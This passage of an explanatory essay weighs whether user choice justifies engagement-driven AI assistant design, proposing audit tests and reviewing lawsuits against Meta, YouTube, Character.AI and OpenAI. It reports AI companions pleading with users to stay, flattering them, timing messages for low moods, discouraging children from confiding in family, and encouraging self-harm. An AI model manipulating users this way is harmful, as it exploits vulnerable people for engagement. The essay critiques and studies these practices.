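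A company can also pass the test just by saving money. Under a flat subscription, shorter replies reduce computing costs, so a company that cared only about profit would be happy to provide them. Some asymmetries also protect users. If Ruth asks the assistant to delete a year of memories, it should probably check that she is sure, but it needn't check when she asks it to remember her sister's birthday.

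### Endorsement

The most direct evidence of reflective endorsement is what people say once they have had time to reflect. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, hold that people must be able in principle to reflect on their motives and endorse them, but don't have to do so every time they act. A company could therefore check with a sample of users from time to time. Anderson and colleagues suggest measuring regret, clarity and progress towards people's goals days or weeks after a conversation.

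A survey of whether users approve of the time they spent with an assistant has to include people who have left. Suppose 1,000 people sign up and 600 are still using the assistant six months later. If 80 percent of those who stayed approve, and 25 percent of those who left do, then overall approval is 58 percent, but a company that surveyed only current users would report 80 percent. It could raise the figure further by asking just after a pleasant conversation, or by having the assistant itself ask, since many people would be reluctant to disappoint it.

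Even an honest survey can mislead when the product has supplied the standard people judge it by. One woman whom Hiniker and colleagues interviewed told her AI boyfriend that she gives up easily. The chatbot replied that giving up was a way of taking responsibility for herself, and she came to see backing down as smart. She would presumably approve of that conversation. She may be right, because some people do push themselves too hard, but her approval can't show whether the advice was good.

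The opposite error is possible too. Someone who is embarrassed about confiding in a chatbot may disapprove of conversations that helped.

### Disclosure

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by targeting and exploiting their weaknesses as decision-makers. An influence is covert if people are not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting them. Persuasion, which gives people reasons to consider, and coercion, which leaves them only one reasonable option, are both open.

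According to the paper, hiddenness matters because people can usually take the many influences on them into account when they decide, but not an influence they don't know about. This suggests testing whether people still respond to an influence when it is explained to them as it operates.

One of the paper's examples resembles Ruth's case. A doctor's advert on a health website is harmless if it only gives contact details to people who are looking for them. But it is manipulative if the doctor is a psychiatrist and the advert appears only to people who seem depressed, at the times of day when they feel worst. Software that writes to Ruth on her low evenings because she is more likely to reply does much the same thing.

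Ruth feeling better after replying would not be a full defence. Susser and colleagues argue that hidden influence does some harm even when it leads people towards their own goals, because it damages their decision-making. They allow that a large enough benefit, such as saving someone's life, can outweigh this harm.

A company could run the test by adding an explanation to the messages it sends to a randomly chosen half of its users. Suppose people answer 60 percent of the messages that have no explanation. If they answer 54 percent of those that have one, nine tenths of the effect remains. If they answer only 15 percent, most of the effect depended on people not knowing what the explanation tells them.

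The result depends on the quality of the explanation. According to Susser and colleagues, people need to know who is manipulating them, how and why, not just that it is happening. A company could game the test with a notice such as "messages may be personalised", which is true but leaves out Ruth's low evenings.

The definition requires intent, which makes it hard to apply to AI, because a model can learn to message people when they feel low without anyone having planned it. The disclosure test does not require intent, because the company can measure whether the effect persists after it explains the timing to users. If the company sees that the effect does not persist and keeps the timing anyway, it can no longer call the influence unintended.

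The test misses pressure that works even when the user recognises it. One person told Hiniker and colleagues that her AI companion would suddenly say things like "Don't abandon me". She found these pleas forced and illogical, yet when she sometimes pressed the button for a different reply, she felt bad, as if she had ignored what the companion said. Explaining the pleas to her would change little, because she already finds them forced.

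Susser and colleagues suspect that open guilt trips are usually failed attempts at hidden ones, and say that manipulation, strictly speaking, succeeds only when its target is unaware of it. That doesn't fit this case well, since the plea affects her even though she has noticed it. Other philosophers define manipulation as a kind of pressure, or as influence that bypasses reason, and those definitions would cover the plea.

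A harmless influence can also fail the test. A joke stops working when someone explains it.

### Exit

If leaving is difficult or means losing something, staying is weak evidence that someone wants to stay. A user might want to leave a conversation, turn off a feature or close an account, and the difficulty and losses can differ for each. An auditor can compare how long it takes to cancel and to sign up, list what users lose by leaving, and count how many people who start to cancel are still paying a month later.

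Some of the obstacles to opting out are technical. Joshi and colleagues point out that Meta AI can learn from a person's activity on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and that users can do little to opt out short of deleting their accounts on all three. They recommend making deletion simple, without prompts that make people feel guilty.

Some obstacles to leaving are emotional. Knox and colleagues observe that relationships with AI companions have no natural endpoint, because a companion can persist indefinitely. A simpler cancellation page would not have much helped one Replika user they quote, who knew that the companion was a program but felt negligent for having created something that seemed to need him or her. The user had read that deleting the account would erase the companion, and wanted to be sure it would be all right.

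As an alternative, Knox and colleagues describe some Tamagotchis, the pocket-sized digital pets of the 1990s, which grew up, found a partner and left without dying. They hypothesise that a happy ending might relieve a user's guilt, but don't test this. A company that imposed such an ending, though, would be cutting off a relationship the user might want to continue.

A company can game the exit test by offering one-tap cancellation while having its character beg the user to stay, or by exporting Ruth's memories in a file that no competitor can read. Counting every painful departure as a failure would be unfair, because people also grieve when they give up something good. The auditor should separate difficulties the company adds, such as a plea or an unreadable file, from the loss of something the user valued.

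### Defaults

A company can hardly claim that users chose a setting they never touched. When Meta compared two ways of offering to hide like counts, far more people had them hidden when hiding was the default. Joshi and colleagues list default settings that benefit AI companies, such as training models on users' conversations unless they object. They recommend keeping role-play and simulated emotion off until users turn them on, and suggest that the default might be a chatbot without any social or emotional layer.

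To judge whether a setting reflects users' wishes, we need to know what share of people actively selected it and what share select it when they have to choose between two equally prominent options. If 90 percent of users have memory turned on, but only 40 percent turn it on when they have to choose, the company can't attribute the 90 percent to what users want.

A company could respond by asking people to choose so often, or at such inconvenient moments, that they accept everything. More decisions do not always give people more control. In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 450 people in the United States used an AI agent that spoke for them in a group chat. Some approved every message, some approved only messages that software had flagged as sensitive, and some approved none. People who reviewed only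 the flagged messages felt more in control, and were better at spotting leaks of private information, than people who reviewed them all. The experiment concerned privacy and lasted about 15 minutes, but it is a reason to ask Ruth about the few settings that matter most to her.

The defaults test is too strict if it fails every setting that nobody chose. Few people choose their spam filter, and most are glad to have one. A company can defend a default by showing that it benefits people, but then it is relying on its own judgement of their interests and should say so.

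### Metrics

Hiniker and colleagues say that companies should never optimise for engagement or attachment, because that would reward clinginess and false intimacy. The metrics test is less strict because it allows a company to track return visits, as OpenAI does, provided the company doesn't put them ahead of evidence of benefit when the two conflict.

A company's decisions show whether it puts use or benefit first only when the two conflict. Suppose a company considers forty changes to its assistant in a year. In 28 cases, use and benefit move in the same direction, so the company would make the same decision whichever one it cared about. Seven changes increase use but reduce benefit, and the company releases six of them. The other five reduce use but increase benefit, and it releases one. The company has favoured use in ten of the twelve conflicts, which is strong evidence of its priorities,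 whatever its published principles.

This test requires the results for rejected versions as well as released ones, and usually only the company has them. The company can also hide the conflicts by choosing a measure of benefit that tends to rise with use, such as a rating at the end of a friendly conversation. This is harder if the company has to name its measure before it sees the results.

A company may fail the test merely because it was careful with statistics. If it measures benefit with a survey of 200 people and use from the records of two million, an apparent fall in benefit may be due to chance, and it can be reasonable to trust the larger dataset more. A company that keeps using this excuse should run a larger survey.

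### Warmth, memory and messages

Ruth's original requests were for a warmer tone, a full memory and occasional unprompted messages. The tests raise different concerns about each.

| Test | User-set warmth | Persistent memory | Unprompted messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | Easy to pass, because one setting can move both ways; fails if a cooler tone doesn't last | Fails if forgetting takes more steps than remembering, or costs her other features | Fails if "stop writing to me" expires sooner than "write to me" |
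| Endorsement | Ask after some weeks, because people's first impressions of warm models fade | Ask after showing her everything it has stored | Ask after a month with messages and a month without |
| Disclosure | Passes if she still wants warmth when she knows that it can bring flattery | Passes if she is content to see which memories shaped a reply | Fails if she stops replying on learning what sets the timing |
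| Exit | Cheap to leave, unless the warm character pleads with her | Costly, because she has to start again elsewhere unless she can take her records | Cheap to turn off, though each message invites her back into the app |
| Defaults | Her choice if she selected it; the company's if an update warmed every user's assistant | The company's choice if memory was on when she joined | Her choice to receive them, but perhaps not the rule that times them |
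| Metrics | Sound advice should outweigh higher retention | Better answers should outweigh the difficulty of switching | Whether the messages help her should outweigh how many she answers |

Warmth is the most likely to count as a real choice, provided the company checks that it doesn't make the advice worse. Memory is more doubtful because the records that make the assistant useful also make it harder to leave. The messages raise the most serious concerns because Ruth's consent to them leaves so much undecided.

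### When the assistant writes first

Ruth asked the assistant to write "now and then", so the company has to decide when. It could follow a schedule she sets, such as seven o'clock on weekdays. It could have the assistant write when something she would want to know about happens, such as a client missing a payment. Or it could let software predict when she is most likely to reply. Ruth would probably recognise either of the first two as what she asked for. Predicting her replies serves the company's measure of success, and it may lead the software to choose evenings when she feels low.

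Joshi and colleagues have no category for a chatbot that writes first, but several of their patterns could appear in such a message, including a reference to a person's past loneliness to keep them talking. Susser and colleagues wrote more generally in 2019 that digital platforms demand people's attention with text messages and push notifications, rather than waiting passively for it as a roadside advert does. Neither group measured how messages from an AI assistant affect people.

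Return visits are useful evidence that the assistant is helpful because people choose to make them. When the assistant messages them first, the choice is only partly theirs, so the company weakens this evidence if it counts each reply as a return visit.

The company could find out how much of Ruth's use depends on the messages by withholding them on random evenings. Suppose she opened the app on 20 evenings out of 30 before the messages began, and now opens it on 26. The company then sends messages on only 15 of the next 30 evenings. If she opens the app on ten of the 15 evenings without a message, she still visits unprompted as often as she used to. If she opens it on only three, she has come to rely on prompts. That might suit her, but the company should ask her before it treats the extra visits as a success.

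### An experiment to separate the explanations

An uneven record of following users' requests may only mean that some requests are harder for a model to follow, or that a cheap plan uses a weaker model. An experiment can rule out these explanations by testing the same request on plans where it affects the company's income differently.

In this invented example, an auditor opens 2,400 accounts with one assistant. Half, chosen at random, are on a free plan with adverts, where longer sessions bring in more money. The other half have a flat subscription, where longer sessions mainly add computing costs. On each plan, the auditor assigns 400 accounts to each of three kinds of request:

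- requests that lengthen sessions, such as fuller replies and more follow-up questions;
- requests that shorten them, such as brief replies and no follow-up questions;
- requests that should not affect use, such as metric units or no bulleted lists.

Before the experiment, the auditor runs a trial on subscription accounts to pick neutral requests that are about as hard for the assistant to follow as the shortening requests. Similar conversations then run on all the accounts for two weeks, after which the auditor checks whether the assistant is still following the requests.

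| Request | Still honoured, free plan with adverts | Still honoured, flat subscription |
|---|---|---|
| Longer sessions | 380 of 400 (95%) | 372 of 400 (93%) |
| Shorter sessions | 260 of 400 (65%) | 344 of 400 (86%) |
| No effect on use | 336 of 400 (84%) | 344 of 400 (86%) |

The gap between how often the assistant honoured lengthening requests and shortening requests was 30 percentage points on the free plan and 7 on the subscription. It would have been about the same on both plans if the company honoured requests regardless of revenue. The 23-point difference has a margin of error of about 7 points, so chance is a poor explanation. A weaker model on the free plan is also a poor explanation, because it should have had as much trouble with neutral requests, which the assistant honoured almost as often on the free plan as on the subscription.

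The remaining 7-point gap on the subscription may just mean the model is bad at being brief. If the free plan had shown the same 7-point gap, the auditor would have had no evidence that revenue mattered.

These results would support the claim that revenue explains where the company is permissive, but they would not show that anyone used choice as a pretext. The company might have run separate A/B tests on each plan and kept whichever version did best, without anyone noticing that the free version had stopped honouring requests for brevity. The experiment would also miss any incentive that both plans share. Attachment helps keep subscribers as well as free users, so a company might encourage it equally on both plans, and the experiment would find no difference.

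### What outsiders can and cannot see

An outside auditor could run this experiment, because it needs only user accounts and time. The company might recognise the auditor's accounts from their repetitive conversations and treat them better, so recruiting real users to make the requests would be safer.

A cheaper method is a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts with a rule for scoring the replies. Joshi and colleagues call for independent benchmarks that measure sycophancy and emotional reinforcement, with public results. Hiniker and colleagues want developers to test chatbots for the manipulative behaviour and insecure attachment that psychologists have described in human relationships. With such benchmarks, anyone could compare two models or check whether an update had made these behaviours more common.

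Benchmarks usually test short exchanges, so they can miss the slow harms that Anderson and colleagues describe, such as growing reliance or hardening beliefs. A model may also behave differently towards someone it remembers. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, a model that gave harmful encouragement to a small minority of users looked normal on standard tests. A single bad reply is also weak evidence. Joshi and colleagues caution that their examples show how a pattern can appear, and that the same prompt may get a different reply another time.

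Outsiders can apply some of these tests more fully than others. They can check symmetry and exit from their own accounts. They can see the defaults, but not how many people changed them. They can survey users about endorsement, but will struggle to find those who left. The disclosure and metrics tests require the company's own records. Without these, outsiders will find it easier to spot an awkward cancellation page than to discover that developers chose a model because lonely people returned to it more often.

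### Optimising for well-being

The tests can expose a conflict between how much people use a system and how much it benefits them, but they don't remove the incentive behind that conflict. Anderson and colleagues propose changing what developers train models to do. They recommend an opt-in mode in which training would reward later outcomes, such as less regret and steady progress towards a person's goals, as well as immediate approval. Training would also include constraints to protect other people, such as the sister Ruth has quarrelled with.

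Users would choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. Ruth might want a concierge for her invoices and a coach for her plan to start a business. If the coach disagreed with her, it would have to give its reasons briefly, and she could overrule it. This keeps the proposal closer to soft paternalism than to a company deciding how she should live.

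One difficulty is technical. If Ruth has several hundred conversations with a chatbot and six months later regrets leaving her job, it is hard to know which replies contributed to her decision, which Anderson and colleagues call a credit-assignment problem. Signals about long-term outcomes are rare and noisy, while ratings and replies arrive all day, so training tends to optimise for ratings. A user may also need the chatbot to change roles partway through a conversation. The paper cites reports of chatbots that remained enthusiastic collaborators after users had mentioned losing sleep or doubting what they were experiencing.

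Regret can also mislead. A model trained to reduce reported regret could learn to give better advice, or to convince people that they have nothing to regret. A developer would need evidence that doesn't depend on the user's opinion, such as whether Ruth's business has any clients.

The mode would do well on the defaults test because people would have to turn it on, but few might use it, as with ranking controls on social media. A company that wanted people to consider the mode could offer it at sign-up, next to the ordinary assistant with an equally prominent button, and ask again after a month.

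## How have courts and lawmakers treated the claim that users chose this?

American courts are now hearing claims that technology companies should pay for harm from the features that keep people using their products. The companies answer in part that people used the products for their own reasons and had tools to control their use. A court can order a company to hand over its records, whereas an auditor who wants to know why the company released one version of a product and rejected another usually depends on its goodwill.

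American negligence law gives some weight to the claim that users chose this. A company must take reasonable care to avoid harm it could foresee, but a court may reduce the damages if the injured person was partly to blame, and someone who knowingly accepted a risk may get nothing. This defence is therefore strongest when an adult understood the risk and could easily have stopped. The best-known cases concern children, and many have ended in settlements, in which a company pays or changes its product without a court deciding whether the accusation was true.

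### The verdict against Meta and YouTube

Kaley, a 20-year-old Californian, started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. She sued Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap, saying that she became addicted to social media as a child and that this worsened her mental health. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial, as Huamani and Ortutay (2026) report in *Meta and YouTube found liable in landmark child social media harm case*.

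Kaley's lawyers built the case around design because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, generally protects platforms from liability for what users post. Judge Carolyn Kuhl ruled that Meta and Google could not be liable for the online bullying Kaley had suffered, but could be liable for their algorithms, notifications, likes, photo filters, autoplay and infinite scroll, according to Courthouse News' *Landmark social media addiction trial heads to jury*.

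Meta's main defence was that Instagram hadn't caused Kaley's problems, rather than that she had chosen to use it. Its lawyer asked whether anything in her life would be different without Instagram, and blamed her depression largely on a troubled home. Google's lawyer said she wasn't addicted to YouTube. Her use had peaked when she was eight, before YouTube introduced features such as autoplay, and she testified that she "just kinda lost interest", as Luciano-Adams (2026) reports in *Jury Hears Closing Arguments in Social Media Addiction Trial*.

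Both companies also pointed to tools that let people monitor and customise their use. They argued that Kaley had turned to the platforms to cope with her troubles or escape them, according to The Washington Times (2026). Escape is a real reason to open an app, and in that sense she chose to. But her lawyers replied that the companies had preyed on a vulnerable child. A designer who knows that unhappy children are the most likely to overuse a feature has a reason to take more care with them.

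Kaley also testified that when people bullied her on YouTube, "Being off of it bothered me more than the comments and the bullying". A usage log would have recorded only that she kept coming back. But a psychiatrist who had treated her for two and a half years said social media had played some part in her problems, though not the main one. This testimony helped Meta less than it might have, because Kaley had to prove only that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in her harm.

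On 25 March 2026, the jury found that both companies had been negligent in designing or operating their platforms and had failed to warn of the dangers. Good Morning America reports that ten of the twelve jurors sided with Kaley on every question, one more than she needed. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and, according to Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026), added punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube. It assigned 70% of the responsibility for the compensation to Meta and 30% to YouTube, leaving none with Kaley or her family.

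If the companies had only failed to give a warning, they could have fixed that by telling children and parents about the risks and letting them decide. The finding about design means that they should also have built or run the product differently. Neither finding settles what a company owes an informed adult. According to a commentary from American University (2026), the verdict faults some design choices without absolving users.

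In June, Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* reports that she found substantial evidence that YouTube had used features that would "maximize engagement to the point of creating addiction", whatever the content. Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google’s Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), a statement from Kaley's side, quotes Kuhl's further finding that Meta had never adequately warned about the harm its features posed to minors. In a ruling of this kind, the judge decides whether the evidence was enough for a reasonable jury, not whether she would have reached the same verdict.

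Meta appealed in July, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), and KIRO 7's *YouTube joins Meta in appealing a jury verdict* reports that YouTube followed within a week. According to the law professor Eric Goldman in Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed*, the companies could argue that product liability law was made for physical products and physical injuries, that Kaley's earlier trauma leaves the cause unproved, that the First Amendment protects editorial decisions, and that Section 230 should also cover design.

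The damages alone will not change how either company does business. The Nation's *A Landmark Suit Against Meta and YouTube Opens the Floodgate* puts Meta's profit in 2025 at about $165 million a day, so its $4.2 million share equals about 37 minutes of profit. The pressure comes from the roughly 1,600 similar claims in the same litigation, of which Kaley's was the first. If all of them won as much, which is very unlikely, the total would be $9.6 billion.

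No other jury in that litigation has reached a verdict. The next two young people whose cases the court selected for trial settled or dropped their claims. Two more, who had already settled with the other companies, settled with Snap after jury selection began, as Novak Jones (2026) reports in *Snap settles with two teens during trial*. The plaintiffs' lawyers expect the next test trials in March 2027.

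### A right to hear a chatbot

The argument that users chose this has come closest to a constitutional claim in a lawsuit over a companion app. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after long involvement with a character on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind the app, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google. Her claims included negligence, defective design and deceptive business practices.

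Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case because the First Amendment protects people who receive speech as well as people who speak. On this argument, users' rights apply whether or not a chatbot has rights of its own. The National Constitution Center quotes the company's claim that listeners may receive speech "regardless of its source". Garcia wanted a court order that would change how the chatbots worked. An article from the American Enterprise Institute explains that such an order would affect everyone who talks to them.

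Garcia answered that a listener's right depends on a human speaker, and that nobody in the case claimed the chatbot's words as their own, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*. She also called the output "probabilistic computations" rather than speech.

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims against Character Technologies go ahead. AM 590 The Answer's *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments* reports that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech at that stage, but found that the company could assert its users' right to receive it. She also allowed Garcia to treat the app as a product where the claims concerned its design. The title of *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* slightly overstates the ruling, because she left the speech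 question open.

Character.AI asked for permission to file an immediate appeal. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, supported the request and argued that the First Amendment must protect AI output as it protects expression made with any other tool. But in January 2026, Character.AI and Google settled with Garcia on undisclosed terms, without admitting liability. So no jury decided whether the app had caused Setzer's death, and no higher court ruled in the case on how far a user's right to receive a chatbot's words protects the chatbot's maker.

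*The Listener's First Amendment*, a law review article, argues that courts should take users' First Amendment right as listeners seriously whether or not the machine counts as a speaker. Its author worries that, without a limit, this right could grow to block regulation of any product that produces words, and admits that the limit meant to prevent this is fragile.

The argument has force against a government that wants to stop adults from talking to a chatbot at all, but it is weaker as a defence of particular ways of keeping them talking. Ruth could still receive the messages she asked for if the law stopped the company from timing them for evenings when she feels low. It is also awkward for the company to speak for its users in a case like Garcia's, because Setzer was one of those users and his mother sued, alleging that the conversations had harmed him.

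### When dependence counts as a defect

A plaintiff who claims that a companion app is defective has to describe a safer one. American courts often ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk without spoiling the product. They may also ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect or lacked an adequate warning.

Claims about dependence are difficult because users may have come for the attachment. A company can argue that a companion app without warmth would be a different product, not a safer version of the same one. This argument is weaker for the goodbyes that Harvard researchers tested. An app that says goodnight politely is still a companion, so a neutral farewell is a plausible alternative to a plea to stay. A plaintiff would still have to show that the plea caused an injury and not just a few more minutes of chat.

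Kentucky's attorney general makes a claim of this kind against Character.AI. The state sued in January 2026 and in October filed a version revealing passages it had previously blacked out. According to NDTV's *Character.AI Chatbots Called Users "Ugly", Encouraged Them To "Starve*, the state alleges that the company designed its products to entice children "in a manner that prioritizes engagement over child wellbeing", and that the products encourage isolation and psychological manipulation. The state also calls the products defective and says that Kentucky's children were subjects of an "uncontrolled experiment".

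The newly visible passages describe chatbots that insulted users and encouraged some to starve or injure themselves. If accurate, they support the allegation that safety measures were inadequate. They are weaker evidence that the company put engagement first, because users have a reason to leave a chatbot that abuses them. Kentucky would need records of how the company designed and tested its characters to prove that claim.

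Character.AI did not immediately comment on the new filing, and has said that it puts users' safety first. Google says it played no part in developing the products. Character.AI has since restricted open-ended chats for minors. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, tried to reproduce the alleged behaviour and couldn't. That result is weak evidence of how the chatbots behaved in 2025, when the conversations allegedly took place, and nobody has explained the circumstances in which users had them.

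OpenAI faces similar suits. Florida's attorney general has sued the company and Sam Altman over ChatGPT, and Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, expects other plaintiffs to use the suit as a model. On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state courts. They accuse it of presenting ChatGPT as safer than it was and failing to protect vulnerable users. Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* (2026) reports that the alleged harms include unhealthy emotional dependence.

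Arizona's allegations about engagement go furthest. The state alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to simulate compassion and prolong use, including by minors, and that ChatGPT sometimes discouraged children from telling their families what they had told the chatbot. OpenAI points to its safeguards and says it keeps strengthening them. As of mid-October, the courts had not tested any of these allegations.

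Arizona can accuse OpenAI of deception while accepting that people may choose a risky product, because the accusation is that OpenAI misled them about the risk. If Arizona could prove this, OpenAI could hardly rely on choices that people made because they were misled. The remedy might then be more honest marketing, although Arizona's complaint about design would still need to be addressed separately.

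The Nation reports two findings relevant to these cases. In a Stanford-led study of nearly 400,000 messages between chatbots and users who showed signs of serious distress, engagement doubled when chatbots expressed love. This doesn't prove that the declarations kept people talking, since deeply involved users may also prompt more of them. In a study of a Reddit forum for people with AI partners, only 6.5 percent had deliberately looked for a relationship. The Nation concludes that the rest stumbled into theirs, but some may have looked without mentioning it in their posts. Still, people who opened ChatGPT for help with work were not choosing a companion at the time.

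### Limits, options and notices

A rule can limit a technique that increases engagement, require a company to let users turn it off, or require only a notice. A settlement that Meta reached with American states in August 2026 uses all three approaches for users under 18. The states had accused Meta of driving compulsive use and misleading the public about the risks. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) announced the terms, which still needed court approval at the time.

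| What Meta agreed to for users under 18 | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Two hours of use a day | A parent can lift the limit |
| No access from midnight to 6 a.m. | A parent can lift the block |
| No display of like counts | The settlement |
| No cosmetic-surgery filters | The settlement |
| A feed without personalisation | The teenager can choose it, and a parent can require it |
| Autoplay turned off | The teenager can choose it, and a parent can require it |
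| A prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous use | The teenager decides whether to stop |

According to EPIC, parents have power over feeds and autoplay. Meta says the prompts will "encourage intentional use". It will also mute most notifications at night and during school hours.

These terms would probably have very different effects. A teenager who wants to keep scrolling can ignore a prompt, and few people change optional settings, as Meta's figures on hidden like counts showed. A time limit that only a parent can lift will restrict many more teenagers, including some who use Instagram happily and in moderation. The stronger rules therefore rely less on the teenager's choice, and are easier to defend for a 14-year-old than for Ruth.

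Competition also affects what a company will accept. If other large platforms agree to similar terms, the daily limit falls to one hour and the overnight block grows to nine hours. About $5 billion of the payment depends on similar deals with competitors. A company that restricts only its own product may lose teenagers to a rival, so a shared limit hurts each company less and protects teenagers better.

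The settlement also gives an independent auditor broad access to Meta's information and the right to report concerns to the states. Outsiders have had less power to check the companies' promises about engagement. But the Center for Digital Democracy objects in *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) that Meta will keep selling young people's attention to advertisers. Meta could look for other ways to hold that attention, so much of the settlement's effect depends on how closely the auditor follows changes that the terms don't name.

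Legislators have both set limits and required notices. California's SB 243, a law on companion chatbots that took effect in January 2026, relies mainly on notices. Operators must say that the companion is an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and at least every three hours they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. They must also have a protocol for messages about suicide. Legislators removed a provision in an earlier version of the bill that would have made operators take steps to stop chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging more use.

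A notice supports choice only if it gives people a fact that could change their minds. Telling Ruth that her companion is an AI would barely help her, because she already knows that. Reminding her to take a break wouldn't help her learn what sets the timing of the companion's messages, which she doesn't know.

California has gone further with social media, with a separate law that restricts personalised feeds for minors. Meta challenged those restrictions in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025). Florida has barred children under 14 from holding accounts on platforms with features it calls addictive. Two trade associations have challenged that law, and according to another AEI article, their case, like Garcia's, involves users' right to receive speech.

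### The cost of limits to other users

Any limit that protects people who are harmed also affects people who aren't. AEI raises this objection to the suits against Character.AI. In its motion in Garcia's case, the company warned that sweeping changes would restrict the public's right to receive protected speech. Damages avoid some of this problem because they compensate one family and leave the product available, although a company that fears more lawsuits may restrict everyone anyway. Another objection is that limits are paternalistic, since an adult may accept a risk that a legislator would refuse.

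Both objections are strongest against a ban on AI companions for adults. They are weaker against a rule that a chatbot must accept a user's goodbye, because the user has just said what she wants. A law could even give users more freedom by requiring companies to honour choices they have a commercial reason to neglect. For example, if Ruth asked for a hard stop after half an hour, the company would have to provide one that worked.

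Chatbots make it harder to separate design from speech, which was how Kaley's lawyers got past Section 230. Autoplay works the same way whatever the next video contains, so Kuhl could tell jurors to ignore the content. When a companion chatbot says it will be lonely without the user, that sentence is both the content and the design feature that keeps her there. A court could treat memory, notifications and their timing as design without judging any words. It would have more trouble treating a flattering or pleading reply that way, and a rule against such replies would probably face a serious First Amendment challenge.

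### A duty of loyalty

Some legal scholars would start from the relationship between the company and the user. A doctor or lawyer knows a client's secrets, has skills the client lacks, and may not use either against the client. Jack Balkin argued in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016) that some online companies stand in a similar relationship to their users. He also held that this relationship gives the state more room to regulate what those companies do with personal information, just as punishing a lawyer for revealing a client's secrets does not violate the lawyer's freedom of speech.

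In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog developed the idea that a company trusted with people's data should have a legal duty not to use that data, or design its products, in ways that conflict with those people's best interests. Getting people to click on a consent form would not release the company from this duty.

A duty of loyalty suits AI assistants well, since people confide in them and ask them for advice. A company bound by it could still write to Ruth, but it couldn't choose evenings when she felt low to raise its retention figures, and her general consent to messages would not excuse doing so. The duty would also apply to flattery, because a financial adviser who praised every plan to keep a client's account would be disloyal even if the client loved the meetings.

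Lina Khan and David Pozen, in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), object that directors already owe duties to shareholders, whose interests may conflict with users' when a company earns money from attention. A statute could put the duty to users first, but a court might then have to make a company give up part of its business model.

"Best interests" is also open to dispute. If a judge decides what is best for Ruth against her considered view, the duty becomes paternalistic. If her interests are whatever she asks for, the duty adds little to a policy of granting requests. A narrower duty would forbid the company to profit from a conflict of interest it hasn't explained to her, and would require it to follow her instructions when they reduce its revenue. A court could apply it without deciding how she should spend her evenings, but the duty would not protect her from a product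 she understands, chooses freely and later regrets.
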